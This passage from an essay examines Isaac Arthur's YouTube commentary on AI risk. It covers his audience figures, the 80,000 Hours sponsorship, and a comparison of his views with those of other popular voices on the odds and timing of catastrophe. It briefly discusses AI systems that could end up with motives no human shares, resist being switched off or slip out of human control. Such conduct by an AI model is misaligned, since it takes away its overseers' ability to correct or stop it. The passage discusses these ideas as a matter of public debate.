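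Arthur has generally expected new jobs to replace old ones. According to the description of *Jobs of the Future*, an August 2018 episode of Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur, this has always happened before, and the new jobs have typically needed more skill because machines "have no minds and little flexibility". The description adds that AI may one day change this. In 2022, Arthur cited widespread help-wanted signs as evidence that AI hadn't yet done so. If machines could learn the new jobs as quickly as people do, their inflexibility would no longer be a reason to expect the pattern to continue.

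The same problem affects his broader optimism. Arthur told Human Progress that a long run of success doesn't justify a prediction by itself, and that it helps to know why the success happened. He believes civilization has grown over the last two centuries because societies learned that people are a valuable resource when treated well and encouraged to learn. If machines come to do most of the valuable work, governments and companies will have less economic reason to invest in people, and people will need some other way to make sure they still matter.

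## Who watches, and how the channel compares with other popular voices on AI

Arthur's ideas about AI reach a large audience that probably came for space. On 25 September 2025, vidIQ's *Top Charts do YouTube*, a page of channel statistics, listed SFIA with 823,000 subscribers and 160 million total views. The channel was then gaining about 2,000 subscribers a month. It had 1.02 million on 19 April 2026, so it must have grown more than ten times as fast in between. AI doesn't obviously explain this. The five newest videos on vidIQ's page were about a possible alien artefact, life on Titan, clusters of space habitats, a discovery on Mars and feudalism in space.

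The number of subscribers overstates how many people watch. The back catalogue of more than 800 videos drew about 1.1 million views in the four weeks to 25 September, according to vidIQ's daily counts. In February 2025, the channel page of Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur showed eighteen videos from the previous eight months, with between 42,000 and 223,000 views each. They averaged about 108,000, or very roughly one view for every eight subscribers. All five videos longer than 45 minutes had more than 130,000 views, while the other thirteen averaged 87,000. Arthur's viewers seem willing to at least start long videos, though a view doesn't show how much of a video somebody watched.

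The surviving copy of that page has no titles, so it can't show whether AI episodes do better or worse than space episodes. Nobody seems to have published separate counts for the two.

### What viewers and AI safety people make of him

Nobody seems to have surveyed Arthur's viewers about AI, so there is no basis for saying he has changed their minds. A useful survey would have to question the same people before and after they watched, because viewers who already doubted the takeover story may prefer a presenter who doubts it too.

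The fan discussion that is easiest to find is about topics other than AI. In *Good YouTube Channel for OAUP*, a thread on the forum of the science-fiction project Orion's Arm, one member recalls that Arthur used to belong to the forum and contributed to some of the project's articles, but nobody discusses his views on AI.

People who work on AI safety don't seem to discuss Arthur much. Chana Messinger runs the video programme at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that now concentrates on the risks of advanced AI. *What's going on in video in AI Safety these days* (Messinger, 2025) lists dozens of people and organisations that make videos about AI safety or might want to. The list includes a physics YouTuber who had made one relevant video and mentions contacts with large general science channels, but it doesn't include Arthur. Messinger warned that it was incomplete, so his absence isn't a judgment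 of him, but it suggests that people in the field don't think of him as a colleague or an opponent.

A commenter on Messinger's list cites a rare survey that detected YouTube's influence. In a 2020 survey of effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources), seventeen people said they had first heard of the movement on a YouTube channel. Nine of them named one of two French channels. A channel can evidently bring people to new ideas, although seventeen is a tiny number and the survey missed everyone who watched but didn't join.

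Audience size may also be the wrong measure. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* proposes weighting viewers by influence, so that an average person counts as 1 and an audience of only the US president might count as a billion. On that scale, Arthur's most important audiences may be outside YouTube. His website lists guest lectures and presentations at institutions including the RAND Corporation, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the US Air Force Academy, but doesn't indicate whether any were about AI.

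### The 80,000 Hours sponsorship

80,000 Hours, an organisation that worries about AI, has paid to reach Arthur's viewers. The description of *Smart Cities* (Arthur, 2023), an episode from 27 April 2023, opens with an invitation to plan a career through a page on the 80,000 Hours website that has Arthur's name in its address. The description of SFIA's *Hive Worlds* (2023), released seventeen days later, opens with the same invitation. *Hive Worlds* is about whether a city could cover a planet. *Smart Cities* does discuss AI, but as a way of running a city.

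At least one of the charity's YouTube advertisements didn't mention AI. *Nice 1min 80,000 Hours ad on YouTube video* has the text, in which the British YouTuber Tom Scott tells viewers about a free career guide, a podcast and a job board. The staff member who negotiated Scott's deal explained that creators should use their own tone and say what they think will work with their audience, but the charity approved his script and the finished video. If Arthur's deal worked the same way, his viewers heard the charity's message in his own words.

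The sponsorship shows that the charity wanted to reach this audience, but not that Arthur shares its view of AI. According to the episode descriptions from Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur, the earphone maker Raycon sponsored his episode on automation and unemployment, and that sponsorship isn't evidence of his economic views either. The charity also had broader priorities in 2023, and announced its present focus on AI nearly two years later.

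Arthur was a small part of a big campaign by the charity, which spent $910,000 on placements with selected creators in 2022. The number of people joining its newsletter rose from 30,000 a year to 167,000 that year, with the help of other advertising and a book giveaway. Science and engineering channels were among its more successful outlets. Its staff expected most new visitors would never change careers because of its advice.

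Between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships. It then found that these weren't attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted. It cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and put more effort into its own material, starting with video. The charity hasn't published separate results for Arthur's episodes. Its test was also narrow, because a viewer who learned something about AI but kept the same job would have counted for very little.

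### Four questions about catastrophe

Popular speakers on AI disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how and when it might happen, and what people should do about it. Robert Miles is the best-known AI safety teacher on YouTube. His alignment channel had 145,000 subscribers when he appeared in Pour's *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles*. He argued on Clearer Thinking for more safety research and education in May 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so what he said there may not reflect all his present views.

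80,000 Hours launched the channel AI in Context in July 2025. Its first long video, *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), retells *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky put their position in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did more than anyone to popularise the singularity, restated his much more optimistic forecast in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

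| | How likely is catastrophe? | By what route? | How soon? | What should people do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur | Possible, with no odds given | Badly defined goals, misuse, or motives no human shares | No date | Fit safeguards and find ways to live with machines |
| Miles | Probable once machines are smarter than people | Machines with the wrong goals | No date | Do more safety research and coordinate development |
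| AI in Context | A serious possibility | Loss of control, a race between developers, or concentrated power | Perhaps within a few years | Learn about the problem and help, including through work |
| Soares and Yudkowsky | Almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence | A superintelligence that nobody knows how to align | Soon after AI reaches human level | Ban its development internationally |
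| Kurzweil | A real danger, but a good outcome is likelier | Mainly misuse and accidents with powerful technology | Human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045 | Manage the risks and merge with the machines |

Arthur is unusual in giving neither odds nor dates. A science communicator might reasonably decline to give odds, because the available estimates are so uncertain. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky work, quotes two from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI. Hinton said that if he were advising governments, he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years at 10%. In April 2024, he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. But a 1% risk and a 50% risk call for very different policies, and Arthur's audience can't tell which is closer to his view.

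Arthur's disagreement with Soares and Yudkowsky is narrower than the book's title suggests. Like them, he fears that a machine that teaches itself could end up with motives no human shares, but he thinks it would have reason to hold back because it couldn't be sure what it was up against. *The Problem* argues that AI won't stop at human ability and will probably surpass people quickly in everything, including science and war. A machine that far ahead could find out most of what Arthur expects it to be unsure about.

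In *After the Singularity*, Arthur spends nearly four minutes on whether humanity would respond with resistance, adaptation or surrender. All three require people to survive the singularity, which Soares and Yudkowsky don't expect. They therefore have to focus entirely on the period before superintelligence exists, which is why they want a ban. In May 2026, the month Arthur released *Don't Panic*, Malo Bourgon, who runs their institute, went on Clearer Thinking and discussed an international agreement.

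Bourgon also worries that whoever controlled a superintelligence would become enormously powerful, though he treats this as separate from the risk of extinction and doubts whether anyone could control one. Arthur's story about the edited list of citizens raises a similar concern, which remains even for a viewer who rejects every story of machine takeover. AI in Context also treats concentrated power as one of the main dangers.

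Kurzweil and Arthur both expect people to put machines inside their bodies, but Arthur doesn't share Kurzweil's confidence about the timetable. He can still sound nearly as hopeful. The description of a recent SFIA episode on an AI-run economy begins, "AI handles optimization; humans handle purpose." This division of labour is attractive, but it depends on AI working toward human purposes, and Soares and Yudkowsky think a superintelligence would have its own purposes and optimise for those.

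John Michael Godier, who also makes videos about future technology and alien life, is the most similar to Arthur and the hardest to place in the table. In October 2026, he had 494,000 subscribers on his main channel and 334,000 on Event Horizon, where he interviews scientists. He doesn't appear to have published odds or a date for an AI disaster. An interviewer can cover AI for years without settling on a view, which is harder for Arthur because he writes and narrates his own essays.

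### Calm and alarm

Even people who think Arthur underrates the danger have reason to value his calm. Somebody who would never click on a video about human extinction might listen to half an hour about AI between episodes on Titan and Mars, and learn why a machine with a harmless goal might still resist being switched off. A calm argument about badly defined goals also stays credible longer than a warning tied to a particular year, because it will be as sound in 2040 as it is now, even if that year passes without disaster.

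Fear can also leave people unsure what to do. One viewer of AI in Context's first video described feeling dread and helplessness, and pointed out that many of the students who watch YouTube won't graduate until after 2027. The viewer compared the video to warnings that climate change will kill everyone by 2030, and asked for more practical advice.

The opposite case is that Arthur's calm leads viewers to pay less attention to AI risk. Most of them can't check an argument about instrumental convergence, but they can see whether he looks worried. If he is well informed and relaxed, many will conclude that somebody else is dealing with the problem. The lost attention does no harm if the danger is small or distant, but it matters a great deal if the danger is large and a few years away, because laws and safety research both take years.

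In *Bella's quick takes*, Bella Forristal, the head of marketing at 80,000 Hours, thinks effective altruists have tried to win an "attention arms race" by staying out of it. Forristal says their calm, rational, dry culture is a poor fit for the way people now find ideas online. Arthur is a partial counterexample, since he built an audience of a million with scripted half-hour essays. But it took him more than a decade, and most of those essays were about subjects people seek out for pleasure.

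AI in Context grew much faster. The team expected its first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million, about as many as Arthur's whole channel would get in seven or eight months at its September 2025 rate. A second video, about the day Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began praising Hitler, had 2.7 million. Each video took about 450 hours of staff time and cost at least $160,000 in total.

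Alarm alone may not explain this success, since the team also credits the cinematic photography, the story, the host and constant testing of titles and thumbnails. An email to the charity's 500,000 newsletter subscribers helped too. There is better evidence that alarm draws viewers in the results of Mithuna Yoganathan, the physics YouTuber on Messinger's list, whose video about *AI 2027* did 8.1 times as well as her average. Her presenting style and existing audience were presumably much the same as usual, so the subject probably made most of the difference. But this is only one video, and *AI 2027* is also a gripping story, which may account for some of the interest.

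It is much less clear what all these views achieved. The average viewer of the first video watched 29% of it, or about ten minutes. The team says it has no good data on who is watching or whether they do anything differently afterwards. It puts the cost of the first video at 11 cents per hour watched, and guesses that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the charity's website. On that guess, the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33.

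People who do act on a warning may not act as its makers hoped, and could even go to work for one of the companies that frightened them. When the first video came out, a critic followed the link to the charity's job board and found that three of the top five vacancies were at companies trying to build AI as capable as people. The critic argued that safety staff at such companies have often helped them to ship products. The charity replied that it leaves out jobs that advance the leading companies' capabilities and lists only those it believes can do good.

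80,000 Hours is still working out which tones and topics will have the most impact. A calm presenter can deliver an alarming message. One viewer, who had been avoiding everything about *AI 2027* for the sake of their mental health, said the host's manner had helped them get through the dark parts. Generalists can deliver alarming messages too. CGP Grey, who has several million subscribers, has compared AI to biological weapons on his podcast: "Nuclear bombs don't walk out of factories on their own, pathogens do."

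Arthur could do the same in the even tone he uses for the death of stars. The Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur website lists an episode about surviving an apocalypse and another giving reasons for optimism, so he doesn't avoid grim subjects. A viewer who wants to know how worried to be about AI needs at least a rough idea of the odds and the time left, and he could give both.
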